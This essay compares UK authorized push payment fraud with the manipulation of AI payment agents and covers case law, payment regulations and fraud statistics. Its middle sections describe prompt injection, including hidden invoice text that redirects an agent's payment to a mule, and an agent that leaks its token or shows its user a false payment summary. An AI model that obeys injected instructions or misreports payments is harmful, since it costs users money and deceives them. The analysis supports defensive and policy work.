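# Authorized push payment fraud as a model for manipulated AI agents

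## How a person or an AI agent can be deceived into paying

Authorized push payment fraud, or APP fraud, is fraud in which a criminal deceives the holder of an account into sending the criminal money. Nobody has to steal a password. The real customer logs in, or walks into a branch, and gives the order. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the yearly count by the trade body for British banks, the opposite category is unauthorized fraud, in which a third party carries out the transaction and the account holder never agreed to it. (What counts as agreement in law is a harder matter.)

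One explanation for the rise of APP fraud is that new defences against unauthorized transfers pushed scammers towards the customers themselves, whom some scammers had come to see as the weakest link. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator heard this explanation and reported it in *Which? push payments super-complaint* (2016), its response to a formal complaint from Which?, a consumer group.

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps for a user, and some of those tasks now include making payments. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* is a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. She argues that as people delegate more judgement to AI, fraudsters have less need to fool the people. The UK has spent a decade collecting data, writing rules and deciding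 disputes about deceived customers. It is still unclear how much of this applies to deceived software, and the answer depends on how both kinds of deception work.

### Push payments, pull payments and the way stolen money moves

In a push payment, the payer instructs a bank or other payment service provider to send money to the payee's account. In a pull payment, the payer gives account details to someone else and consents to that party taking the money. The Payment Systems Regulator counts direct debits, cheques and card purchases as pull payments, even though shoppers tapping a card may think they are sending money.

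A single set of card scheme rules also covers the card, the start of the payment and its execution, while no one system governs a transfer between bank accounts from end to end, according to *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025), a paper from the company that runs the UK's Faster Payment System. The consumer group Which? complained in 2016 that people get less protection when they send money to a scammer themselves (a "push" payment) than when a fraudster takes it (a "pull" payment).

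Faster Payments is the real-time network behind most British bank transfers, and it carried about 94% of the individual payments that UK Finance recorded as APP fraud in 2025. Its speed is the victim's main difficulty. Pay.UK examined more than 7.7 billion immediate payments made between January 2024 and September 2025. The receiving bank had to accept or reject each payment within a limit of 10 to 15 seconds, and acceptance made it irrevocable. Banks rejected only 0.2% of the payments. In another 5% of cases, the receiving bank accepted the payment before it could credit the payee's account, and the payer still could not call the money back. Pay.UK presents this finality as a virtue because a shop wants to be sure of its money before it hands over the goods, but a defrauded customer would want to be able to reverse the payment.

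*How Faster Payments work*, Pay.UK's guide, explains that a customer cannot cancel a payment once it has gone, but that an industry process called Credit Payment Recovery sets out the help a bank must offer if the payment was sent in error. This process can return only the money still in the receiving account, and fraudsters have organized themselves to move it out before it can be recovered.

The payer holds an account at the sending firm, and the payee holds one at the receiving firm. In a fraud, the receiving account often belongs to a money mule, which the glossary in Frontier Economics' *APP fraud evaluation final summary report* (2026) defines as a person or account used to receive, move or transfer criminal funds, often on someone else's behalf. The account is in the mule's name, but the fraudster controls it. RUSI's *Following the Fraud* (2025) traced money through known mule accounts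 using data from Lloyds Bank. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Over half of fraud payments in money mule account* (2025) reported that just under 28% of the value in that study left within 15 minutes and another 25% within the hour, while less than 15% stayed beyond a day. The figures cover two months of 2024 and only mules that one banking group had identified. If they are close to typical, a victim who raises the alarm after an hour is too late to stop more than half the money from leaving the account.

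The odds of recovering the money get worse once it crosses a border. The PIE task force, an industry group that advises on international payments, wrote in *Enhancing cross-border payments* (2026) that tracking of mule accounts "remains ineffective", partly because privacy laws stop payment firms in different countries from sharing data.

### An invoice scam, hour by hour

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3088945* describes a dispute that shows the whole sequence. The Service settles customers' complaints against British financial firms.

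On 27 May 2019 a car dealer phoned a company director, Mr G, to say that the car his company was buying had arrived. The dealer wanted £78,000 in its account before Mr G collected the car at midday the next day, and emailed an invoice after the call. A fraudster intercepted the invoice and changed the bank details. The email Mr G received had the name of the person he had just spoken to and included the car's registration number. It had no spelling mistakes, and the only visible flaw was a missing ".uk" at the end of the sender's address.

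The sum exceeded the company's £25,000 single-transaction limit, so the next morning Mr G's brother took a printed copy of the invoice to a branch of Danske Bank. The cashier passed the invoice to the manager. The brother signed a form, which included advice to confirm account details independently with the payee, and at 10:40 the bank sent the money by Faster Payments. By his account, the cashier told him the money would arrive by the end of the day.

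Because of that remark, Mr G had no reason yet to suspect theft when he reached the dealer around lunchtime and heard that the money had not arrived. He rang the bank at 14:03 to ask for an urgent call back. At 14:15 the fraudster moved £19,832.85 out of the receiving account. The bank told Mr G at 15:51 that the money had definitely reached HSBC, and at 16:08 he learned that the dealer did not bank with HSBC. Two minutes later he alerted Danske, which recovered £58,167.15 but not the rest.

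The bank's safeguards had all worked as designed. A transaction limit forced a visit to the branch, staff handled the invoice, and a customer signed for the transfer. These steps confirmed that the company wanted to send £78,000. The customer had to find out whether the account belonged to the dealer, since the UK's name-checking service, Confirmation of Payee, did not launch until 2020. The ombudsman called the case finely poised but ordered Danske to refund the loss, finding that Mr G and his brother had acted reasonably and that correct information about timing would have exposed the fraud before the money moved.

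The account holder here was a company, and the man at the counter was acting for it, using bank details he had received from someone else. Fraudsters were therefore deceiving delegates before AI agents existed, and banks and ombudsmen already deal with such cases.

In other cases, even a careful reader may find few signs of fraud. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *How we helped with a complaint about an intercepted invoice scam*, a director called Bilal received a genuine invoice from a regular supplier. Minutes later, a second email claimed that the supplier's usual account was being audited and gave a different one, to which he paid £12,000. The fraudster had broken into the supplier's email account and sent the second email from its real address, so a check on the sender would have found nothing wrong. Bilal discovered the fraud days later, when the supplier asked for its money.

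The usual defence is to phone the supplier on a number found outside the invoice and the email chain. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6221632* (2026), a company had lost £13,474.52 to a scammer. The ombudsman recommended this check but concluded that it would probably have failed in this case, because the scammer had also built the supplier's supposed website and any number on it would have led back to the scammer.

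### How software comes to read an invoice and pay it

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent combines the model with a program that gives it tools, such as functions to open an email, read an attachment or send a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and returns the result as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Abbasova writes that such a system, given a clear objective, can break the work into steps, search for a supplier and complete the transaction on its own. An assistant that only recommends products leaves the payment to the user. Abbasova recounts that ChatGPT was listing copycat websites of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley in June 2026, but a shopper who bought from one of them would still have made the payment themselves.

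To pay, the agent needs credentials that the payment firm accepts as a sign that an order comes from its customer, such as a saved card number, a login or an access token the customer has approved. Software already routinely instructs banks in the UK. Under Open Banking, regulated third parties can start a payment on the payer's behalf, and Pay.UK put their share at around 8% of Faster Payments in 2025. The company in the £13,474.52 case paid this way. It entered its Barclays details in the app of Wise, another payment firm, and Wise requested the money from Barclays. The software in such payments passes on an order that a person has just given, whereas an AI agent can compose the order itself from material it has read, some of which comes from strangers.

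The design of language models makes AI agents vulnerable to deception. A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the contents of an email all enter the same sequence and pass through the same layers of the network. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model predicts the next token from the text so far, and that nothing inside it marks one passage as an order and another as information.

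In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, an intruder types a command into a form that expects a surname. Programmers solved that problem with queries that keep commands separate from data, so the database can never execute what was typed into the form. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can label a passage as an untrusted document, which helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that labels "do not create a hard security boundary".

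Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. Hiding the line takes no skill. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) mentions white text on a white background, which a person cannot see but the model receives like any other text.

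Injected instructions often fail. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports 5,200 trials on 13 models, in which the highest compliance rate was 8%, among the smaller models. But a criminal who can email thousands of invoices at almost no cost can tolerate a low success rate.

The effect of a successful injection depends on which tools the agent can use. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that a less privileged outsider tricks into acting for them. A tricked model that can only summarize email will produce a bad summary. If it can also make payments, the designer should assume that an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to the payment tool.

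### The £900 invoice

Abbasova gives a hypothetical case that combines deceiving a person and deceiving an AI agent. A microbusiness, a firm with perhaps a handful of staff, lets an AI agent settle its routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice for £900 (a figure added here) that appears to come from a regular supplier and contains hidden instructions to use new bank details. The agent reads the whole document, including the hidden text, treats the new details as part of its job and sends the money.

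To the sending firm, the payment looks routine. The credentials are valid, the sum is within the owner's limit, and the order comes from software the owner chose to connect. Seconds later the transfer is irrevocable, and the mule can start emptying the account. The owner didn't click on or approve anything that day, and may learn of the problem only when the real supplier asks for its £900, as Bilal did. Even if the owner had opened the invoice, it might have looked ordinary.

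This is a manipulated payment, meaning that an AI agent made it with valid credentials because a third party deceived the agent. It is also a redirected payment, like Mr G's, because the money was meant for a genuine payee but went to a fraudster.

In both authorized push payment fraud and the manipulation of AI agents, a third party deceives a person or agent with authority to pay. The payment passes every check because the checks are designed to catch impostors, and the payer is not one. This resemblance suggests that the rules made for deceived people should guide the rules for deceived agents.

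Each step can be challenged. Mr G paid because he believed something false about whose account it was. Hidden text can make an agent pay with a bare command and no false story, so "deceived" may not mean the same thing in both cases. The claim about checks held for a British bank in May 2019, but a bank that compares the payee's name with the name on the account may notice a mismatch that Danske could not.

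The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the reasons for protecting deceived people hold for agents as well. The ombudsman sided with Mr G partly because he had taken the care expected of a reasonable person in his position. The owner of the microbusiness never saw the invoice, so any test of reasonable care would have to apply either to the owner's decision to delegate, perhaps months earlier, or to the way the software read the invoice.

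## What counts as an authorized payment

If the owner of the microbusiness asks for the £900 back, the bank will first ask whether the owner authorized the payment. British payment firms must refund unauthorized payments almost at once. If the payment was authorized, the owner would have to rely on the reimbursement requirement, a separate UK rule under which payment firms refund eligible victims of APP fraud. Nobody at the business looked at the payment before it left, so whether the owner authorized it depends on what they agreed to when setting up the agent.

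### Consent in the UK regulations

Under regulation 67 of the *Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payer authorizes a payment only by consenting to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, using the form and procedure agreed with the payment firm. The payer can also consent through a payment initiation service provider, a regulated third party that starts payments under Open Banking. A payer who has consented to a series can withdraw that consent at any time, and any later payments in the series are then unauthorized.

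HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* (2026), a consultation paper, acknowledges that the regulations predate AI and asks whether the rules on consent and liability need updating. The existing rules still suit delegation fairly well. An instruction to settle routine invoices below £1,000 looks like advance consent to a series of payments, so the bank need not show that the owner saw each one. Disputes will be about whether a payment belonged to the series, and regulation 67 contains no test for that.

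When a customer denies having authorized a payment, regulation 75 requires the payment firm to prove that it authenticated the payment, which roughly means checking the credentials, that it recorded the payment accurately, and that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected the payment. The firm may still lose, because a record that someone used the customer's card or login is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to show that the customer authorized the payment. Similarly, an AI agent that pays with valid credentials passes the bank's authentication whether or not its user consented to the payment.

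If the payment was unauthorized, the firm must refund it by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem. The firm can delay only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and formally reports them. The customer must report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months.

The customer may still bear some or all of the loss. The firm can charge up to £35 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument (such as a card or an agreed login procedure), but usually nothing if the customer could not have detected the loss, theft or misappropriation before the payment. Customers bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they deliberately or through gross negligence broke the terms for using the instrument or failed to take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe. Whether giving a login to an AI agent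 breaks those terms depends on the bank's contract.

One exception could matter for agents. A customer who did not act fraudulently owes nothing towards an unauthorized payment if the bank should have required strong customer authentication and did not. This check requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they possess and something they are. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* that an agent cannot supply its user's fingerprint. A bank that lets agents skip the check for convenience may lose the defence that the customer was grossly negligent.

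Under these regulations, the owner of the microbusiness gets nothing back if the payment was authorized. If it was unauthorized, the owner gets back at least £865 of the £900 within days, unless the owner acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

### Why deception does not undo consent

In February 2018 a man who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, contacted Robin Philipp and persuaded him and his wife Fiona that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". In March Mrs Philipp went to a branch of Barclays twice and ordered transfers of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her to check each transfer, and she confirmed both. The couple lost most of their life savings. Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that a bank must hold back a payment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its customer is being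 defrauded.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that a bank has a strict duty to carry out its customer's valid orders and no general duty to judge whether they are wise. Mrs Philipp's lawyers argued that she had never really intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment, held that an intention based on a false belief is still an intention. He distinguished doing something by mistake from doing it deliberately because of a lie. Mrs Philipp meant to send £700,000 to the two accounts that received it. The fraud entitled her to claim the money back from the fraudster, but Barclays had not deceived her, so her order to the bank stood.

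Much of the judgment concerns agents in the older legal sense, people authorized to act for someone else, the principal. The "Quincecare duty" requires a bank to make inquiries before it pays if it has reasonable grounds to believe an agent is defrauding its customer. The duty is named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a 1988 case about a company chairman who misappropriated a loan. Mrs Philipp wanted the court to extend it to customers whom outsiders had deceived.

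Lord Leggatt refused because he traced the duty to the limits of an agent's authority. No reasonable customer would authorize an agent to steal from them, so an agent who tries to do so lacks actual authority. The agent may still have apparent authority if the customer has led the bank to believe that the agent may act. Apparent authority protects the bank only if the bank relies on it reasonably. A bank that ignores signs of dishonesty cannot charge the payment to the customer's account.

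A manipulated AI agent is closer to Mr G's brother, who took a falsified invoice to the counter at Danske Bank in good faith, than to an agent stealing for itself. The UK Supreme Court addressed honest delegates in passing, saying that when the customer is a victim of APP fraud, the bank must carry out a clear order from the customer or from an agent with apparent authority. If software counts as such an agent, the bank can rely on that passage.

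Whether it counts is unsettled. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised the problem in a July 2026 speech quoted in Pinsent Masons' *'High' priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). Ordinarily a principal is responsible for what an agent does within its remit, and the agent is responsible if it goes further. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot be responsible for anything. Bailey asked whether an AI agent is therefore better seen as a tool, with its user liable for everything it does. On that view, the £900 order was the owner's own.

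Another part of the reasoning in *Philipp* may help the owner. Mrs Philipp already knew the facts that supposedly should have alarmed Barclays, namely the size of the payments, their destination and the unfamiliar payees, so the bank had no reason to think she would change her mind if she learned what it knew. Lord Leggatt accepted that it may be right for a bank to check with the customer first if it has reliable information that the customer lacks, such as a warning from the police, though he left the exact test open. The owner of the microbusiness does not know that £900 is going to a new account, while the bank can see the account number. If only the owner's own knowledge counts, the destination might sometimes be a reason for the bank to ask, but if the owner is treated as knowing whatever the agent has read, the bank is in the same position as Barclays.

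Later claimants have looked for other ways to hold payment firms responsible. According to Solicitors Journal's *Moorwand v Hamblin*, Gareth and Marilyn Hamblin lost £160,000 to a fraudster who directed the money to an account held by a shell company set up with a stolen identity. The Hamblins sued the receiving firm, Moorwand, in the shell company's name. They argued that the fraudster who emptied the account was the company's dishonest agent, so Moorwand should have made inquiries before paying the money out.

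The High Court agreed in 2025, but the Court of Appeal found for Moorwand in 2026 because nothing had put the firm on inquiry, as Simmons & Simmons' *Court of Appeal reinstates decision of no breach of Quincecare duty* (2026) explains. The law firm Irwin Mitchell, in *Quincecare, APP Fraud and the Search for a Remedy* (2026), considers the ruling specific to its facts. Such a claim concerns what the receiving firm noticed about its own customer, so it should matter little whether the fraudster fooled a person or an AI agent into sending the money.

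Banks may also have a duty to try to get the money back. Mrs Philipp reported the fraud on 27 March 2018, but Barclays did not try to recall the payments until 31 May. The Supreme Court doubted that an earlier attempt would have worked but allowed her to pursue that part of her claim. Claims against Starling Bank and Revolut have since been settled or discontinued, so whether this "retrieval duty" exists is still an open question, according to the law firm RPC in *Payment fraud*. This duty too would arise after the payment, once the customer had reported the fraud, and would not depend on who or what gave the order.

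### The American rule and the borrowed card

In the United States, Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and protects consumers' accounts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer furnished an "access device" (a card, a code or any other means of getting into the account), unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

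Suppose a woman lends her debit card to a neighbour to buy $50 of groceries, and he spends $500. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary on the rule, makes her fully liable. It gives a family member and a co-worker as examples of people who might exceed their authority in this way. If a stranger tricks her into giving up the card and uses it himself, however, the commentary treats the transfer as unauthorized. Her liability depends on whether she chose to give the other person the power to pay, and her private limits on that power do not bind the bank until she notifies it.

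The exception applies only to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organization. The full definition, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, lists corporations, government agencies, estates, trusts, partnerships, proprietorships, cooperatives and associations, but not software. If an AI agent is not a person, it cannot fall under the exception for a person with a borrowed card, which could help the consumer. But a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it, so somebody other than the agent must have initiated the payment, and there are several candidates.

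The consumer may have initiated the transfer, using the agent as a tool. It then falls outside the definition of an unauthorized transfer, and the consumer bears the loss. Or the company that runs the agent may have initiated it. A company counts as a person because it is an organization, so if the consumer gave it the login, the exception applies and the consumer again bears the loss. This second reading doesn't apply when the consumer runs the agent on their own computer, because no company is running it.

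The consumer wins only if writing the instructions that the agent followed counts as initiating the transfer. In the consumer's favor, the fraudster had no authority and the consumer got no benefit. But the fraudster never held the access device, and the commentary's example of fraud concerns someone who obtained it. Regulation E's text does not settle which reading is right.

American lawyers and bankers differ on how uncertain this is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note from the US law firm Goodwin, calls the division of losses between users and banks largely settled. In its view, a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting payments unless the user had revoked the authority or the bank broke its own security procedures. A symposium paper from the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says the existing rules have "an uncertain application"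 to agents' payments. Goodwin's prediction may well prove right, since two of the three readings lead to it. But the commentary's examples are people, and a court would have to extend them to software.

Businesses have less protection because Regulation E does not cover their accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorized. An American owner of the microbusiness would therefore probably lose the $900 regardless of what the agent was allowed to do.

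### The bank's argument

A British bank that wants to treat a manipulated payment as authorized can argue as follows.

1. The user empowered the AI agent to order payments.
2. The agent ordered this payment.
3. The order was within the limits that the user had set.
4. A third party's deception does not undo consent.
5. The user therefore consented to the payment, and it was authorized.

The user can rarely deny having empowered the agent, and regulation 67 allows consent in advance. It is less clear that the agent ordered the payment. A user could argue that the fraudster ordered it, because the fraudster chose the account and wrote the command, and the software merely passed it on. The bank can reply that a fraudster also chose the account number in Mr G's case, and nobody thinks the fraudster gave the order to Danske Bank. But Mr G read the invoice and decided to pay it. It is hard to say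 how much an agent must decide before an order counts as its own, and neither the regulations nor *Philipp* addresses the point.

The user's best objection is that consent to pay a supplier is not consent to pay whoever an invoice names. One version of this objection is too broad, because it would make every APP fraud an unauthorized payment, which the Supreme Court has ruled out. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that the booking carried an unspoken condition that the ticket be usable. The owner of the microbusiness could likewise claim an unspoken condition that the supplier's money reach the supplier. But Mr G had the same purpose when he paid for the car, and Mrs Philipp did not want to enrich criminals. If a purpose of this kind limited consent, their payments would be unauthorized too.

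The objection is stronger if it is based on the receiving account. Mr G and Mrs Philipp each approved a payment to a particular account and were wrong about who controlled it, but the owner of the microbusiness never approved the mule's account. In Lord Leggatt's terms, Mrs Philipp meant to make her payment because of a lie, whereas the owner may never have meant to make this one. The bank can rely on the ruling that deception does not undo consent only if it first shows that the owner consented to the payment.

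The bank will answer that an agent's purpose is to fill in details its user has not seen. If consent lapsed whenever the agent filled one in wrongly, the bank would become the insurer of software it neither built nor chose. It can also appeal to apparent authority, since the customer connected the agent and told the bank, in effect, to accept its orders. This is a strong reply under the common law. The test under Regulation 67, however, is whether the payer consented, and the regulation does not mention what the bank reasonably believed. The court in *Philipp* did not have to decide whether an agent's apparent authority amounts to the payer's consent under that regulation.

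Much therefore depends on who was supposed to choose the account. In her commentary for RUSI, Abbasova separates authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to select recipients. The objection holds if the user fixed the accounts, but not if the user left the choice to the agent. Many users will not have clearly done either. The law firm Ashfords, in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), proposes asking whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority. That test is sensible for a judge but gives a bank little guidance in the seconds before a payment goes out.

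### Five payments

If the owner gave the agent a list of suppliers and their account numbers and told it to pay only those, the £900 payment to a mule was outside the series of payments the owner had consented to, and the owner has a good claim to a refund. If the owner told the agent to pay invoices using whatever account details they carried, the bank has the better argument. The bank has the burden of proof, but most of the evidence will be in the agent's settings and records, which the bank may never have seen.

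The answer also depends on what kind of company provides the agent. If the company is a payment initiation service provider, regulation 69 forbids it to change the payee or amount the payer specified. An agent that replaced the supplier's account with a mule's would seem to break this rule if the owner had specified the account. The bank would have to refund an unauthorized payment first and could then recover the money from the company if the company was liable. The company would have to prove that no deficiency linked to its service had affected the payment, which could be difficult if its software had acted on a stranger's hidden text. A bank that supplied its own agent would face a similar difficulty.

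The objection has less force when an agent picks a fraudulent shop. Suppose a user asks for walking boots under £150 from any online retailer, and planted reviews steer the agent to a shop that takes the money and sends nothing. The user delegated the choice of payee, and the money went to the payee the agent chose. The user's complaint is that the shop was dishonest, and in *Philipp* a payee's dishonesty did not make the payment unauthorized. Ashfords counts a similar example among the hard cases because the user did not reasonably expect this outcome. But no deceived payer expects the fraud, and it is difficult to see why consent should be narrower when software chose the shop.

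A buyer in the United States who paid by credit card would have another remedy. Goodwin explains that a separate rule, Regulation Z, lets consumers dispute a purchase that the seller did not deliver as agreed, even though they authorized the payment.

When an agent exceeds its spending limit, whether the payment was authorized can depend on where the user set the limit. Suppose the limit was £1,000 and the agent paid £4,000. If the user and the bank had agreed the limit, as regulation 71 allows, the payment was outside the agreed consent and the bank's systems should have stopped it. If the limit existed only in the agent's settings, the user still did not consent to £4,000, but the bank had no way of knowing that. In that case, the wording of regulation 67 supports the user, but the bank can argue that the agent had apparent authority.

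Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons says the underlying difficulty is that no one can allocate the loss until someone works out whether the agent exceeded its authority. In its article on new rules, the firm suggests that regulators might split authorization into two stages, one for the budget and one for checking each payment against it. American consumers would probably do worse, because the commentary on Regulation E makes them fully liable when a person with their access device exceeds the authority they gave, and Goodwin applies that principle to AI agents.

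An attacker can also stay under a limit of £1,000 per payment by splitting £4,500 into five payments of £900 to the same mule.

The easiest case is stolen credentials, where a thief copies the agent's access token for the account and orders a payment directly. The user gave authority only to the agent, so in the UK the payment is unauthorized, and the user owes at most £35 unless they were grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. Under Regulation E the consumer also has a strong claim, because the thief had no authority and the consumer did not give the thief the means of access.

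This produces an odd contrast between the £900 invoice and a stolen access token. Hidden text in an email could tell an agent either to pay a mule or to reveal its token. If the agent reveals the token and the criminal uses it to send £900 to the mule, the owner should get a refund, but the owner may not get one if the agent sends the same £900 itself. The fraudster, the email and the loss are the same in both cases, and the owner was equally careful or careless.

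Finally, a manipulated agent may show its user a false summary of a payment and ask for approval. Suppose the message reads "Pay your usual supplier £900 at its usual account", but the agent's payment order contains the mule's account number. This looks like what Lord Leggatt described as an act that the person never meant to do, and the user's click should not count as consent to the payment that went out. If the message instead shows the mule's account number with a false claim that the supplier has changed banks, a user who clicks "approve" has consented to paying that account because of a lie, as Mrs Philipp did, and the payment is authorized.

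The outcome therefore depends on exactly what the screen displayed, which a record of the user clicking "approve" is not enough to establish. Signed mandates, which are cryptographic records of what a user allowed an agent to pay, may preserve better evidence, but they cannot by themselves show that the user understood what they signed.

### Between two refund routes

Abbasova argues in her RUSI commentary that payments like the £900 one may not be covered by either of the two UK refund routes. They may be too "authorised" for the rules on unauthorized payments, because the owner knowingly gave the agent power to pay, and too far from a human decision for the reimbursement requirement. She says the rules on APP scams cover a fraudster who acts dishonestly to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to an unintended recipient, and she finds it unclear how this applies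 when the target is software.

Only some manipulated payments risk falling into this gap. If the agent went beyond what its user consented to, the user can claim a refund for an unauthorized payment. If the agent showed a person a false summary and the person approved the payment, the fraudster deceived a consumer through the agent, which fits the wording. The difficult cases are those in which the user gave the agent wide discretion and nobody looked at the payment. The fraudulent shop is one such case, and so is the £900 invoice if the owner left the account number to the agent.

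A literal reading of the wording goes against these users. "Deceive" and "persuade" normally refer to someone who can come to believe something. People do speak of manipulating a machine, but the object of all three verbs is "a consumer", and the microbusiness owner knew nothing of the invoice and was not manipulated into anything. Pinsent Masons expects that the regime will probably need extending to cover agents manipulated by prompt injection, which suggests the firm does not think the present rules clearly cover them.

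The reimbursement requirement protects charities and microbusinesses as well as individuals, so "consumer" here must include organizations. A fraudster can deceive a charity only by deceiving whoever handles its payments, so the wording must already allow for deception through a delegate, at least a human one. For example, if a bookkeeper falls for a false invoice, the charity is a victim even if its trustees don't hear of the invoice until the money has gone.

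The other reply is that the gap exists only if the agent's order counts as the owner's but the deception that produced it does not. To show that the payment was authorized, the bank treats the agent's order as the owner's. The deception of the agent should then count as a deception of the owner, and the reimbursement requirement should apply. If the agent is too separate from the owner for that, the bank has a harder time explaining how the owner consented to pay an account that only the agent had seen.

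A bank could consistently hold that the owner is bound by the agent's order and was never deceived, though that result is unattractive. Apparent authority exists to protect people who rely on an agent's orders, and it can make an order binding without attributing the agent's mistakes to the principal. The reimbursement rule's phrase about deceiving a consumer is there to identify the victims who should get their money back. An ombudsman or a court would have to decide whether that purpose justifies reading "consumer" to include the software a consumer uses.

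Parliament did not require such a narrow test. As the UK Supreme Court noted in *Philipp*, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 refers to payment orders "executed subsequent to fraud or dishonesty" and leaves the Payment Systems Regulator to decide which of them qualify for reimbursement. That phrase does not mention a deceived consumer. The £900 payment followed a fraud whether the fraudster fooled the owner, a bookkeeper or an AI agent, so the regulator could probably close this gap for Faster Payments by changing its own definition, without a new Act.

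## What UK fraud data show about two kinds of deception

The cost of a wider definition to payment firms depends on which frauds that work on people would also work on AI agents. British banks have sorted their customers' losses by type of scam since 2020, so the types can be compared one at a time.

Account holders lost £576.4 million across 248,070 cases of APP fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance. These losses were 19% higher than in 2024. Losses to unauthorized fraud were larger, at £703.4 million, but fell by 5%. The average loss was about £2,300 per APP case. It was about £184 per unauthorized case, since nearly all of the 3.8 million unauthorized cases involved a payment card.

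The gap between the two totals has since narrowed. In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorized losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to UK Finance figures reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation found British policies had reduced APP fraud losses in their first year, though UK Finance's figures also include payments those policies don't cover, such as international transfers.

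### What the banks count

UK Finance collects the figures from its members. Its 2026 report lists 35 contributors, including Barclays, HSBC, Monzo and Danske Bank but not Revolut or Wise. A case is one account with a confirmed loss, so a person with two defrauded accounts counts as two cases, and a fraud that the bank stops in time is not counted. Losses are gross, so Mr G's £78,000 would count in full, although Danske Bank recovered most of it. The figures exclude frauds that victims never report, and they include a fraud only once a firm confirms it, which for an investment scam can be years after the first payment.

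The APP figures cover bank transfers only. They exclude card payments to fake shops, which do not fit UK Finance's definition of unauthorized fraud either, because the cardholder made the purchase. An agent that shops with a saved card could therefore lose its user's money without adding to either total. UK Finance also divides APP payments by channel (branch, internet, telephone and mobile banking), but none of these channels identifies payments that an AI agent ordered.

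### Redirected payments and malicious payees

UK Finance groups eight types of scam into two kinds. In a redirected payment, which it calls "malicious redirection", the payer intends to pay a legitimate payee but is tricked into paying a malicious third party. Mr G, for example, was wrong about whose account he was paying. In a malicious payee scam, the payer knows whose account it is and believes the purpose is legitimate, but is wrong about what the account's owner will do. The owner is a fraudster who may, for example, disappear without delivering the goods.

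The table gives the figures for 2025. The average is the loss divided by the number of cases, and the share returned includes refunds from the victim's bank and money recovered from the receiving account.

| Scam type | Kind | Losses | Cases | Average loss | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate | Redirected payment | £41.3m | 2,305 | £17,900 | 48% |
| CEO | Redirected payment | £5.6m | 197 | £28,400 | 20% |
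| Impersonation of police or bank staff | Redirected payment | £55.5m | 6,016 | £9,200 | 80% |
| Other impersonation | Redirected payment | £36.9m | 18,435 | £2,000 | 80% |
| Purchase | Malicious payee | £118.1m | 175,809 | £670 | 78% |
| Investment | Malicious payee | £221.5m | 14,893 | £14,900 | 48% |
| Romance | Malicious payee | £39.2m | 6,335 | £6,200 | 67% |
| Advance fee | Malicious payee | £58.4m | 24,080 | £2,400 | 60% |

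In a CEO scam, the fraudster poses as the head of the victim's organization and demands an urgent payment. "Other impersonation" includes demands to pay fictitious fines and tax bills. In an advance fee scam, the fraudster asks for money now and promises something larger later, such as a lottery prize or an inheritance. This category also includes deposits on cars and holiday rentals that do not exist.

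Some of these types fit their group loosely. Mrs Philipp's transfers to "safe accounts" would count as impersonation, and so as redirected payments, but the fraudster had invented the reason to pay, and no genuine payee was expecting her £700,000. Invoice scams fit the definition much better, because a real supplier is expecting the money.

Losses from redirected payments fell from about £220 million in 2020, over half of all APP losses, to £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter. Losses to malicious payees rose from about £200 million to £437 million over the same period. They rose 35% in 2025 alone, and all four types of malicious payee scam reached their highest level on record. The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, when investment, purchase and advance fee scams together caused about 72% of APP losses, based on figures in Business Quarter.

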